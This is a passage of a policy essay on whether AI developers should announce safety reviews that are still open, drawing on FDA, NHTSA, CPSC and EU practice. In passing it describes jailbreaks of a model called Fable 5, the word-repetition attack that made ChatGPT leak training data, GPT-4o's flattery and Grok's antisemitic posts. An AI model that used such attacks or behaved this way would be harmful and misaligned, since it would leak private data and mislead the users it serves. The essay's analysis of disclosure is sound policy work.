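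The FDA no longer uses the "Early Communication" title. Since 2010 it has used a single type of notice, the Drug Safety Communication, instead of several for different audiences, according to the Pink Sheet's *Drug Safety Communications Are Not Crisis Management Tools, FDA Says*. Gaffney (2012), in *FDA Releases New Safety Communication Strategy*, describes draft revised guidance that set out the standard format and still covered emerging information.

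The FDA also publishes a quarterly list of potential signals, which Congress required in a 2007 law. The first list, published on 5 September 2008, named 20 drugs, according to PharmTech's *Quarterly Reports Notify Public of Potential Safety Issues*. Each entry names a drug and a possible risk identified at least partly from the FDA's database of reported side effects. The FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* explains that a listing means the agency is evaluating a signal and has not determined that the drug has the risk. The FDA later adds its decision, which may be that no action is needed.

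The agency archives a quarterly report only after dealing with every signal in it. In 2026 the page still listed reports from 2015, 2016 and 2017 as current, which suggests that at least a few evaluations have been open for most of a decade. That is a poor record of finishing evaluations, but without a public list nobody outside the agency could see it.

An AI developer could publish a similar list fairly cheaply, next to its existing status page for outages. The software company that makes the scheduling tool might check it every week. The clinic probably wouldn't, so it would still depend on the software company to pass on anything relevant.

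European regulators instead put an inverted black triangle in the leaflets of some medicines. It means that the medicine is under additional monitoring, often because it is new or because regulators want more long-term data, and the leaflet asks people to report side effects. Britain was already using a black triangle in November 2010, when *Tiotropium* (2010), an article from the MHRA, the UK medicines regulator, showed one beside Spiriva Respimat. This is a different inhaler from the HandiHaler, which the FDA had cleared ten months earlier, but it contains the same drug. The triangle does not indicate any particular concern, so it is more like a standing warning than a review notice. But regulators can remove it, so it is more informative than a permanent warning. A developer could mark a newly released model in the same way for its first few months.

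Early alerts for medical devices come later in the process. The FDA began a pilot in November 2024 for five groups of devices. *How Early is Too Early?* (Gonzalez and Walsh, 2025) lists these as cardiovascular, gastrorenal, general hospital, obstetric and gynaecological, and urological. *FDA accelerates medical device safety alerts to reach public within days* (Moura, 2025) reports that the agency issued 17 alerts during the pilot. On 29 September 2025 the FDA extended the alerts to all devices that a company is removing or correcting because of a potentially high risk.

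According to the FDA's *What is an Early Alert?*, the agency may not yet have decided that the company's action counts as a recall when it issues an alert. But the company has already decided to act. Moura reports that the alerts appear within days of a manufacturer telling its customers, whereas the public used to wait months for a formal classification. Patients therefore hear sooner than they used to, but the hospital that bought the device has already been told. Such an alert would not have helped Fable 5's users, who needed to hear before the developer acted.

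### Driving software under public investigation

NHTSA publishes a short document when it opens a defect investigation. It names the product, describes the alleged fault, estimates how many vehicles are affected and counts the known crashes. Several current investigations concern software that drives cars, which makes them the closest existing examples of public safety reviews of deployed AI systems. They are at various stages:

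- **Petition.** Someone asks NHTSA to investigate, and it decides whether to do so. On 9 October 2026 it opened a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. The evidence in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) includes three links to videos.
- **Preliminary evaluation.** NHTSA examines reports and questions the manufacturer. In October 2025 it began looking into whether FSD runs red lights and breaks other traffic laws. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* reported that this covered 2.88 million cars and 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. How far it had got by late 2026 is unclear.
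- **Engineering analysis.** This is a more detailed technical investigation. NHTSA has to carry one out before it can seek a recall, according to Chakraborty (2026), in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. The investigation of FSD in poor visibility reached this stage in March 2026.
- **Recall query.** After a recall, NHTSA checks whether the repair worked. It opened one on Waymo's behaviour around school buses on 6 November 2026.

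NHTSA can also open an audit query to check a manufacturer's claim that a vehicle meets safety standards. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency opened one on Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, on 3 September 2026, the day Tesla put the first few into commercial service in Austin. Passengers could therefore have known about the inquiry from their first ride.

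#### Tesla

The visibility investigation began with four crashes. By March 2026 NHTSA had counted nine, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions such as glare, or did not warn the driver until just before impact. Tesla judged that its update might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA also suspected that limits in Tesla's data had led the company to under-report crashes. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the engineering analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and that three FSD investigations were open at once.

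None of this established a defect, but a driver could use it immediately by taking over when the sun is low or the road is dusty. The publicity also has a downside for Tesla. On 2 July, NHTSA sent the company a list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), and published it. In it, NHTSA asks for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which is awkward for Tesla because it had stopped using radar. The letter appears to be the latest public step, and the analysis has not yet led to a recall.

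#### Waymo

The school bus case shows that a review notice can also be useful after a correction. Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating its software on 17 November 2025, and it filed a recall on 10 December. NHTSA now says that most of the incidents it identified happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Its new query covers whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny. Both statements could be true, and a parent or a school district can consider both without waiting for the agency to decide.

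By late November, Waymo had filed two recalls for further problems, one for entering closed freeway lanes and one for failing to stay stopped when police direct traffic by hand. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that California had barred Waymo's cars from its freeways days earlier, saying that three had driven into closed construction zones and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. The recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo was still developing the repair for the closed-lane fault when it announced the recall, so even a notice of a finding may arrive before there is a fix.

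Even when documents about an investigation are published, a Tesla owner has to look them up or hear about the investigation in the news, and a pedestrian has even less reason to check. The documents also omit information. Bot Mutiny notes that the total number of school bus incidents is hidden, and Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn from redacted federal crash records.

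### The objection that an open review proves nothing

The main objection is that people will take the opening of a review as a finding that the system is unsafe. Tiotropium is one example of a concern that came to nothing, and two Tesla investigations are others. On 22 June 2026 NHTSA said it was investigating a crash in Katy, Texas, in which a Tesla reportedly using a driver-assistance system hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). By 16 July federal investigators had said that the driver pressed the accelerator all the way down, which suggested that the software was not to blame, according to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). Two weeks earlier NHTSA had closed an investigation, open since 2022, into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas,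 citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

Supporters of early notice can reply that the agency can state plainly in the notice that nobody has reached a conclusion, and can close the review as publicly as it opened it. The FDA did both with tiotropium (Spiriva). The wording only partly worked, because readers saw the FDA's caveats alongside more alarming material. On the day of the first notice, a trade publication ran the headline *Pfizer/Boehringer Ingelheim's Spiriva Linked To Stroke In FDA MedWatch Alert* (2008). The article said "may be linked" and quoted the FDA's request for caution, but the headline included neither. Four days later, in *FDA reviewing information about potential Spiriva stroke side effects* (2008), a law firm repeated the FDA's advice not to stop taking the drug and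 then offered a free consultation to anyone who had suffered a stroke on it.

That is a good reason to write notices carefully, and a weaker reason not to send them.

Adapted for the clinic, the FDA's wording might come out like this:

> We are looking into reports that the model may treat some urgent messages as routine. We have not concluded that it does, and we are not advising you to stop using it. Until we know more, you may want a member of staff to read any message that mentions a symptom. We will post an update here by 30 April, whatever we find.

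The precaution and the date matter most. If the clinic isn't told what precaution to take, it can only worry or switch the tool off. It also needs the date to tell a review that is still running from one the developer has forgotten.

Speed is a harder problem. FDA and NHTSA reviews often take months or years, which leaves plenty of time for a notice to be useful, but some AI faults leave much less. If a regulator had followed the FDA's practice and given xAI 24 hours' warning of a notice about Grok's antisemitic posts, the notice would have come out after the bot was offline.

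It also matters who closes the review. The FDA and NHTSA do not sell the products they investigate, and a large trial and a vote by outside advisers supported the FDA's decision on tiotropium. A developer that reviews and clears its own model is asking customers to take its word. It could make its conclusion easier to trust by publishing the tests it ran, so that customers could repeat them on the same snapshot, unless the developer has retired it.

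## The view that users should be told only after a finding

AI developers often act as though users should hear about a problem only after someone has confirmed it. For example, OpenAI told ChatGPT's users nothing during the weekend it spent checking the GPT-4o update. Developers rarely defend this practice in public, and the detailed arguments for it come mostly from makers of ordinary consumer goods and their lawyers.

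### The case for waiting

Most people can't do much with an unproven allegation. If a clinic told patients that its scheduling tool might misjudge urgent messages, and they all phoned instead, its two receptionists would have to take every call. Investigators who don't yet understand a fault may also recommend the wrong precaution.

Suspicion can also remain after a review clears a product. Some people who read about the investigation will never read about its result, and the maker may lose customers over a fault that did not exist.

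The last argument is that users who receive too many notices will stop reading them. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) receives confidential reports of possible defects from companies, and it tells businesses that many of these reports require no corrective action. If it announced every report, many announcements would concern products with no serious hazard. A developer with hundreds of millions of users presumably receives complaints all day. A clinic that received a notice about each complaint would soon stop reading them, and might miss one about chest pain.

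This argument applies better to consumers than to a software company, which can pay someone to read notices and test the model. It also depends on how many reviews developers open, which outsiders don't know.

### How American law treats a possible defect

US consumer product law comes closest to putting this view into practice. Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires companies to tell the government about a possible defect early, and section 6(b) limits what the government can then tell the public. The first two steps below come from CPSC's guidance to businesses, and the rest come from the text of section 6(b), in the U.S. Code's *Public disclosure of information*.

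1. A company learns that its product may have a dangerous defect. Nobody needs to have been hurt. If the company is truly unsure whether it has to report, it can investigate first, normally for no more than 10 working days.
2. It reports to CPSC within 24 hours of having reportable information. CPSC encourages companies to do so while their own investigations are still running, and advises them, "when in doubt, report".
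3. CPSC keeps the report confidential unless the company agrees to publication, CPSC files a complaint alleging a substantial hazard, the two sides sign a settlement on a remedy, or CPSC publishes a finding that public health and safety requires faster disclosure.
4. Before CPSC releases any information that identifies a manufacturer, whatever its source, it must normally send the company a summary at least 15 days ahead and let it comment. CPSC must also take reasonable steps to make sure that the information is accurate and the disclosure fair. If the company asks, CPSC has to publish its comments too.
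5. If the company calls a document inaccurate and CPSC disagrees, CPSC gives at least five more days' notice, and the company can ask a federal court to block the release.
6. If CPSC publishes something inaccurate or misleading, it must retract it in an equivalent manner.

These limits fall away in some cases, for instance when CPSC has reasonable cause to believe that a product breaks a safety rule.

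The "finding" in the third step concerns urgency, so CPSC can make one without proving that a product is defective. It can therefore name a product during an inquiry if it is willing to state publicly that the danger is too urgent to wait, as it did with Peloton in 2021.

### The Peloton Tread+

The Tread+ was a home treadmill whose rear roller could drag children, pets and objects underneath. Most of these dates come from the later settlement, CPSC's *Peloton Interactive, Inc* (2023):

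- **December 2018 and into 2019:** Peloton received reports of people and objects pulled under the machine, including some injuries. It began moving a warning label to the rear and considered adding a guard, but did not report to CPSC.
- **3 March 2021:** Peloton learned that a six-year-old had died under a Tread+.
- **4 March:** Peloton reported to CPSC. By then there were more than 150 reports, including the death and 13 injuries. CPSC had to issue a subpoena for some customers' contact details.
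- **Later in March:** Peloton made the death public, and CPSC announced that it was investigating.
- **17 April:** CPSC warned people with small children or pets to stop using the machine.
- **5 May:** CPSC and Peloton announced a recall of about 125,000 treadmills.
- **January 2023:** Peloton agreed to pay $19,065,000, of which $16,025,000 was for reporting late and the rest for distributing 38 treadmills after the recall. It did not admit breaking the law.

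The March announcement was a review notice. The April warning is harder to classify, because CPSC wrote that its staff believed the Tread+ posed serious risks to children, but also that it was still investigating. Peloton called the warning "inaccurate and misleading" and maintained that the machine was safe if owners followed the instructions. CPSC printed this reply at the foot of the warning, as section 6(b) requires. CPSC had more or less reached a conclusion, and Peloton rejected it. Anyone who wants to wait for a finding therefore has to decide whose finding counts, since waiting for Peloton to agree would have delayed the warning by another 18 days.

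The warning hurt Peloton's share price, which fell 10% the following Monday (Wahba, 2021, *Peloton shares tank as feud with consumer agency over treadmills heats up*). But Peloton had not been wrongly accused. In the recall announcement (CPSC, 2021), its chief executive, John Foley, apologised for the company's first response to the agency. CPSC's warning had counted 39 incidents and the settlement counted 150, although the two totals may not cover the same kinds of event.

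Owners could also act on the warning before a remedy existed. CPSC told those who kept using the treadmill to use it in a locked room, unplug it afterwards and store the safety key elsewhere. It had reason to be specific, since at least one child was apparently hurt while a parent was running on the machine.

Confidentiality is supposed to make companies willing to report early. Peloton had that protection throughout and still waited more than two years to report. In a statement on the penalty, CPSC (2023) accused Peloton of "keeping vital safety information secret". This case doesn't support the claim that confidentiality encourages early reporting, but one company can't settle the question, since firms that report promptly because of it rarely make the news.

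### The Rock 'n Play

Critics of section 6(b) more often cite the Rock 'n Play, a sleeper that held babies at a 30-degree angle. Fisher-Price sold about 4.7 million starting in 2009. More than fifty infants died while using the sleepers over ten years, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021), a staff report based on company documents and interviews.

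CPSC wrote privately to Fisher-Price on 6 February 2018 to ask for a full report. Ten days later the company told CPSC that it knew of 14 deaths but did not believe the product was defective. CPSC's count that day was 17. One CPSC official wrote "Holy cow!" and expected the commissioners to "flip". In April, Fisher-Price presented a consultant's analysis that estimated a lower risk of death in the product than in cribs and bassinets. CPSC staff thought the comparison was unsound, partly because it undercounted second-hand cribs, but they thought they had too little evidence to call the product a hazard, and they commissioned a study.

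On 31 May 2018 CPSC issued an alert warning that babies had died in inclined sleepers and urging parents to use the restraints. It did not name the Rock 'n Play or Fisher-Price, an omission the committee's staff attribute to section 6(b). Parents might have recognised the description, but they could not have learned from it how many of the deaths involved their model.

In early 2019 CPSC accidentally disclosed the product's name when it sent the magazine Consumer Reports data on injuries and deaths without removing the names of products and makers. It asked the magazine to destroy the data, and the magazine refused. Consumer Reports counted at least 29 deaths linked to the Rock 'n Play and asked CPSC for comment on 1 April. The same day, CPSC sent Fisher-Price a draft warning that named the product, and gave it 24 hours to comment instead of 15 days. CPSC published the warning on 5 April,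 14 months after its first letter, and the recall followed that month. The study's final report, in September, concluded that none of the inclined sleepers tested was safe for infant sleep.

The committee's staff conclude that the Rock 'n Play might still have been on sale in 2021 if not for the accident. Elliot Kaye, a CPSC commissioner and former chairman, told Congress in 2019, "People die because of Section 6(b)".

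I think the secrecy probably did cost lives, though nobody can say how many.

Known deaths rose from 17 to 29 to more than fifty, but some of the later additions may have been older deaths reported late. Section 6(b) was only one cause of the delay. CPSC already had the power to shorten the comment period, and used it within hours of the magazine's call. For most of the previous year, its staff had been unsure what they could prove.

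The case also tests the claim that people can't act on an unproven allegation. The American Academy of Pediatrics had recommended since 2005 that babies sleep on their backs on a firm crib mattress. A parent who heard about 17 unexplained deaths could have followed that advice the same night. However, the 2018 alert advised using the restraints. The study later supported a much stronger precaution, which was to stop using inclined sleepers for sleep. Early notices are most useful when there is an alternative that is safe whatever the cause turns out to be.

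### The defence of section 6(b) and the attempts to repeal it

The law firm Mintz sets out the defence in *Consumer Product Safety Act, Section 6(b)* (2020), which treats sections 15(b) and 6(b) as a bargain. CPSC gets the information it needs, the public can trust that what CPSC releases is reasonably accurate, and companies report more readily because they worry less about misleading publicity. Trade associations made similar points when CPSC proposed looser rules in 2014, warning that the changes would lead to the release of inaccurate information and could discourage cooperation. The consumer group Public Citizen disagrees, arguing in *Delay and Secrecy* (2019) that big companies use section 6(b) to delay safety information rather than to correct errors.

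Bills to repeal the provision have not become law. In April 2021, five days after the Peloton warning, Senator Richard Blumenthal and Representatives Jan Schakowsky and Bobby Rush introduced the Sunshine in Product Safety Act. Crowell & Moring's *New Bills Seek to Repeal Controversial Provision of Product Safety Act* (2021) describes it as the first attempt at full repeal in recent memory. Schakowsky and Blumenthal tried again in March 2023, according to Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Blumenthal Introduce Legislation to Strengthen CPSC's Power to Warn Consumers* (2023).

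In August 2025 CPSC also withdrew the 2014 proposal to change its own rules, along with a 2023 revision of it, according to CPSC's *Disclosure of Interests in Commission Proceedings* (2025). CPSC explained that it had developed other ways to release safety information and did not regard section 6(b) as a bar to disclosure. Schakowsky's latest bill, introduced with Representative Kevin Mullin on 20 November 2026, aims to raise the penalties CPSC can impose, according to *Schakowsky, Mullin Introduce Legislation to Enhance Consumer Protection* (2026).

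So section 6(b) remains in force, but the agency that applies it has struggled. CPSC regained its quorum only on 8 September 2026, when a new commissioner took office, according to its *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* reports that after more than a year of cuts, former staff fear the agency is weaker than ever. The case for making the public wait for a finding is weaker if the agency lacks the staff to reach one.

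The manufacturer's protection comes with a duty to tell an outside authority within days. An AI developer that copied only the silence would leave out that duty. If the developer of the clinic's model told nobody, it alone would decide how long the clinic waited. Suppose the tool handles 40 messages a day that mention a symptom. It would handle 400 of them during an inquiry of 10 working days before the clinic heard anything, and more than 10,000 during one as long as CPSC's into the Rock 'n Play.

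### The duty to warn after a sale

A company can also owe its customers a warning under liability law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, set out the duty in section 10 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). Restatements are not binding, but many courts draw on them, and states differ on this duty. Under section 10, a seller has to warn after the sale if a reasonable seller would do so, which depends on four conditions:

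- The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- It can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
- It can get a warning to them that they can act on.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

The duty to warn therefore begins when the seller knows of a substantial risk, which can be well before an official finding. A single complaint would rarely be enough. But according to the Institute's commentary, a seller with reasonable grounds to suspect a serious hidden risk may have to investigate, and can't avoid the duty by refusing to draw an obvious conclusion. At the clinic, one misjudged message about chest pain probably creates no duty to warn. The duty probably does arise if the developer's tests reproduce the error in a tenth of similar messages, even if the developer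 is still looking for the cause and the review is still open.

Developers of hosted models can meet the middle two conditions more easily than most manufacturers can. A treadmill company may not know who bought a machine second-hand, but a developer has an account for every direct customer and can show them a message on screen. Developers have more difficulty reaching the clinic, which is two companies further down the chain.

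Courts have not settled whether a hosted model is a product. The *Restatement* defines products mainly as tangible goods, but includes other things if people distribute and use them in a similar enough way. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the death of a teenage user. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. That was an early ruling, and the parties later agreed to settle. If courts decide that a hosted model is a service, ordinary negligence law might still require a warning in many of the same situations.

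The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026 to products newly placed on the market, covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when it released the product. The new directive removes that defence where the defect comes from software, an update, or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A hosted model normally stays under its developer's control for as long as it runs.

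The directive gives individuals a right to compensation but does not require anyone to announce reviews. A patient harmed by a late appointment could claim, but the clinic could not claim for lost business. Still, a developer that suspects a fault and leaves the model unchanged may now be liable for harm that occurs while it investigates. The directive also lets courts consider a recall or other safety intervention when they judge whether a product was defective, but under its preamble an intervention alone creates no presumption of a defect. That should slightly reduce the legal risk of acting early.

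### Anthropic's argument about recalls

Among AI developers, Anthropic came closest to defending this view in the statement it published when it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. It objected to the US government's threshold for removing a model, arguing that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a commercial product used by hundreds of millions of people.

The argument depends on the difference between universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards very broadly, and narrow ones, which extract some forbidden help in particular circumstances. Anthropic wrote that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, despite thousands of hours of attempts, and that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow ones. It therefore relied on several layers of defence, including monitoring to catch attacks that got past the safeguards.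 Anthropic concluded that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, every leading developer would essentially have to stop releasing models.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is fairly strong. A flaw that every competing product shares is a poor reason to remove one of them, since customers will move to another. The argument is weaker if the recalled model can do more damage than its rivals once somebody gets past the safeguards. Anthropic denied that it could, citing its own review of the evidence, which the government had shared only verbally.

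The argument gives some support to silence about minor flaws. If narrow jailbreaks turn up regularly in every model, a notice about each would give customers little information they could use, and a general warning at release might serve them just as well. Anthropic pointed out that it had given such a warning when it launched Fable 5.

A recall needs strong evidence because it takes a product away from everyone. That does not justify silence about a review that could end in withdrawal, since a notice leaves customers free to keep using the product. American liability law draws a similar line. Under section 11 of the *Restatement*, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government has ordered a recall under a statute, or if the seller starts one voluntarily and carries it out carelessly. The duty to warn in section 10 requires no such order.

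Anthropic also asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It may have meant transparent to developers, but customers would benefit from transparency too. Without contradicting its argument about recalls, Anthropic could have told them on the afternoon of 12 June, before the directive arrived, that officials had raised a concern about Fable 5, that it considered the concern minor, and that they should check whether their software could run on Opus 4.8.

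## The view that regulators and dependent businesses should be told first

Some people want developers to tell regulators and dependent businesses about a review first, because they can do more with the information than users can. A regulator can order the developer to act, and a software company that builds on the system can change how its tool works, but a patient at a clinic that uses the tool can do little. Under this approach, a developer that saw signs of a serious problem would tell regulators and businesses privately, keep the details confidential while someone could still exploit the flaw, and tell the public later. Security researchers have handled software flaws in roughly this way for decades. The published proposals for AI only partly cover this approach, because they mostly concern confirmed problems rather than ones still under review.

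### Why some people should hear first

One message from the developer to the software company could protect every clinic that uses the company's tool. The company's engineers can turn a vague warning about a model into a specific instruction for a receptionist. Patients whom the developer notified directly would first have to find out whether their clinic used the model.

The reason to keep a review confidential is that a public notice can help attackers. Suppose Anthropic had announced in June that it was checking whether a certain kind of request got past Fable 5's safeguards. Customers would have learned that something might be wrong, but so would anyone who wanted help with a cyberattack, and published flaws attract attackers.

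That reason covers only some faults. Nobody can attack the clinic by knowing that its tool underrates patients who play down their symptoms, and it is hard to see who could have exploited GPT-4o's flattery. The software company should still hear about such a fault quickly, because it can act on the information, but the developer has no security reason to ask the company to keep quiet.

### Coordinated disclosure in software

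Security researchers call their method coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use. The usual steps are:

1. The person who finds the flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. The maker confirms the flaw and works on a fix. If several products share it, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can bring in the other makers.
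3. A deadline runs from the first report. The CERT Coordination Center normally allows 45 days. Project Zero, a research team at Google, allows 90, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw.
4. The maker releases the fix and the finder publishes the details. If the deadline passes without a fix, the finder can publish anyway.

The deadline is the main difference between this approach and the confidentiality that American law gives makers of consumer products. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) first wrote to Fisher-Price about the Rock 'n Play on 6 February 2018. Under a 90-day rule, parents would have learned the product's name by 7 May 2018, almost 11 months before CPSC published it.

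In July 2025 Project Zero also began publishing a short entry within about a week of reporting a flaw to its maker. The entry gives the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, without technical details. The team hoped this would help businesses that build on other companies' software be ready to install the fix when it came. The entry is close to a review notice, and it shows that a researcher can disclose an inquiry without revealing how to exploit the flaw.

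Researchers have also used the method on a hosted model. In July 2023 a group led by Milad Nasr found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it print pieces of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. The delay probably did ChatGPT's users little harm, since they could not have removed anything from the training data themselves.

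Customers have to install fixes for ordinary software themselves, and attackers can study a fix to learn what it repairs. The developer of a hosted model can install a fix for all its customers at once, so it has less reason to wait before publishing. But AI fixes are often incomplete. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5, for example, still let the reported technique through in a small share of cases. The same technique may also work on a competitor's model. A developer that waited until nobody could exploit a jailbreak anywhere might never publish, so a fixed deadline matters even more for hosted models than for ordinary software.

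### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has turned part of this practice into law. The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware that connect to a device or network. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms. Manufacturers have to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident that affects a product's security. The reports go to a national computer security incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a summary of the rules, gives these deadlines:

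- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem
- a full notification within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident

The authorities therefore learn of a problem while the manufacturer is still investigating it. In guidance quoted by the technology news site TechTarget, the Commission expects manufacturers to update their reports "as their internal investigations advance".

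Article 14(8), which cyberresilienceact.eu reproduces, also requires the manufacturer to inform affected users, and all users where appropriate, after it becomes aware of the problem. It must tell them about any steps they can take. If the manufacturer is too slow, the response team may tell users instead. After consulting the manufacturer, the team can also inform the public about a severe incident if this is needed to limit the damage.

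The law is less strict about notifying users than about notifying authorities. *Get Ready*, a guide from the law firm Skadden (Werry, Kerr-Shaw et al., 2026), notes that customer notices have no strict deadline or required format, and that authorities usually keep the reports they receive private. In exceptional circumstances, the response team can also delay passing a report to its counterparts in other countries, for instance while a coordinated disclosure is under way. ENISA adds a flaw to the public European database only once a fix or other remedy exists.

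Article 14(8) comes closest among the rules in force to giving users a right to a review notice, because they can hear about a flaw before anyone knows its cause or full extent. But the duty to tell them starts only after attackers have exploited a real vulnerability or a severe incident has happened, so someone has already made some kind of finding. A suspicion that the clinic's tool misjudges chest pain would not count, because such a misjudgment isn't a security problem.

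Many hosted models also fall outside the Act. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance, explains that the Act normally applies only if the user downloads, installs or otherwise receives the software, and that software running remotely is regularly out of scope. Remote systems that an installed product needs to work are a partial exception, if the product's manufacturer developed them or is responsible for them. A chatbot's phone app could therefore bring some of its servers into scope, while the same chatbot in a browser probably would not.

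### Adapting the idea to AI

O'Brien, Ee and Williams set out an early version of this view for AI in 2023. Besides fallbacks and contract terms that allow corrections, they suggest sorting customers into three tiers before anything goes wrong: individual subscribers, commercial users such as Slack, and safety-critical users such as the makers of mental health apps. The developer would contact the safety-critical users first and explain what they could switch to. O'Brien and colleagues think a public announcement, an email and a later online update may be enough for individual subscribers.

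They also suggest that service contracts should excuse the developer from its uptime guarantees during an emergency, so that it is under less pressure to restore a dangerous model. The software company might dislike that clause, but it would know in advance that it needed another way to book appointments.

The plan has the developer alert governments and industry partners earlier, as soon as staff have confirmed an incident and while they are still working out how severe it is. O'Brien and colleagues mention coordinated disclosure as a possible format when the fault is in the system's design. They say this is more awkward for AI than for software because AI developers may have to discuss fixes with their competitors, which would probably take outside incentives such as regulation.

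*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a wider reporting system that would cover near misses and signs of dangerous capabilities as well as actual harm. Governments would receive everything. Other developers and independent experts would receive information about risks and safeguards, but not commercial secrets, and developers would have to contribute reports in order to receive them. The proposal does not include users or dependent businesses among the recipients. To protect reputations, reports to other developers could leave out the company's name. That might work between developers, but a dependent business that saw such a report could not tell whether the model it used had the fault.

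*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, legal protection for researchers who look for them in good faith, and a coordination centre to send each report to everyone it might affect. The centre would help with flaws that several models share. If a researcher found that three developers' models underrated the same patients, the centre could alert all three developers, and perhaps the companies that build medical tools on their models. The proposal is mainly meant to get reports to people who can fix a flaw, so it wouldn't guarantee that the clinic is notified.

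Some developers already have a private channel for sharing safety information. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, firms including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities with each other. It is unclear how they use the agreement. If they use it as intended, a developer's competitors could learn about a flaw before its customers do.

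### What AI law requires

The EU AI Act distinguishes the provider of an AI system, which puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it in its work. The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or for sorting emergency patients. The clinic's tool is a borderline case, but if it counts as high-risk, the software company would be the provider and the clinic the deployer. The developer of the underlying model would be a supplier and would not be directly subject to most of the high-risk duties.

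Amendments in July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, delayed many of these duties, including those in Articles 20 and 26. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

Article 73, on serious incidents, has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But its practical effect before December 2027 is doubtful, because it binds providers of high-risk systems and the amended *Article 113* delays most of the rules that decide which systems are high-risk.

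The EU has a separate code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the underlying duty to report serious incidents is binding. The National Law Review notes that the Omnibus did not change the timetable for the provisions on these models.

The table compares these rules with the Cyber Resilience Act and two American state laws.

| Rule and start date | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Do users learn of it? |
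|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 (September 2026) | An exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident | National response team and ENISA; affected users | 24 and 72 hours, then a final report; no fixed deadline for users | Yes, if it affects them |
| AI Act, Article 20 (December 2027 or August 2028) | The provider has reason to think that a high-risk system breaks the Act | Distributors and deployers; also the authorities if the system presents a risk | Immediately | Deployers hear about the correction; the public does not |
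| AI Act, Article 26(5) (December 2027 or August 2028) | A deployer has reason to think that a system presents a risk, or identifies a serious incident | The provider or distributor, and the authorities | Without undue delay; immediately for an incident | Only the deployer, which makes the report |
| AI Act, Article 73 (August 2026, but see above) | A serious incident that the system caused or probably caused | The authority where it happened, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the widest disruption | No |
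| AI Act, Article 79 (August 2026) | An authority has good reason to think that a system presents a risk | The company responsible; the Commission and other countries if the problem crosses borders | At most 15 working days to correct a breach | Only through the correction |
| EU code of practice, Commitment 9 (August 2025) | A serious incident involving one of the most capable models | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 2 to 15 days; updates every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | No |
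| California's SB 53 (January 2026) | A "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that injures someone | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No; anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act (January 2027) | A safety incident involving one of the largest developers' models | The state | 72 hours | No |

None of these rules gives a user or a dependent business a general right to hear that a safety review is open.

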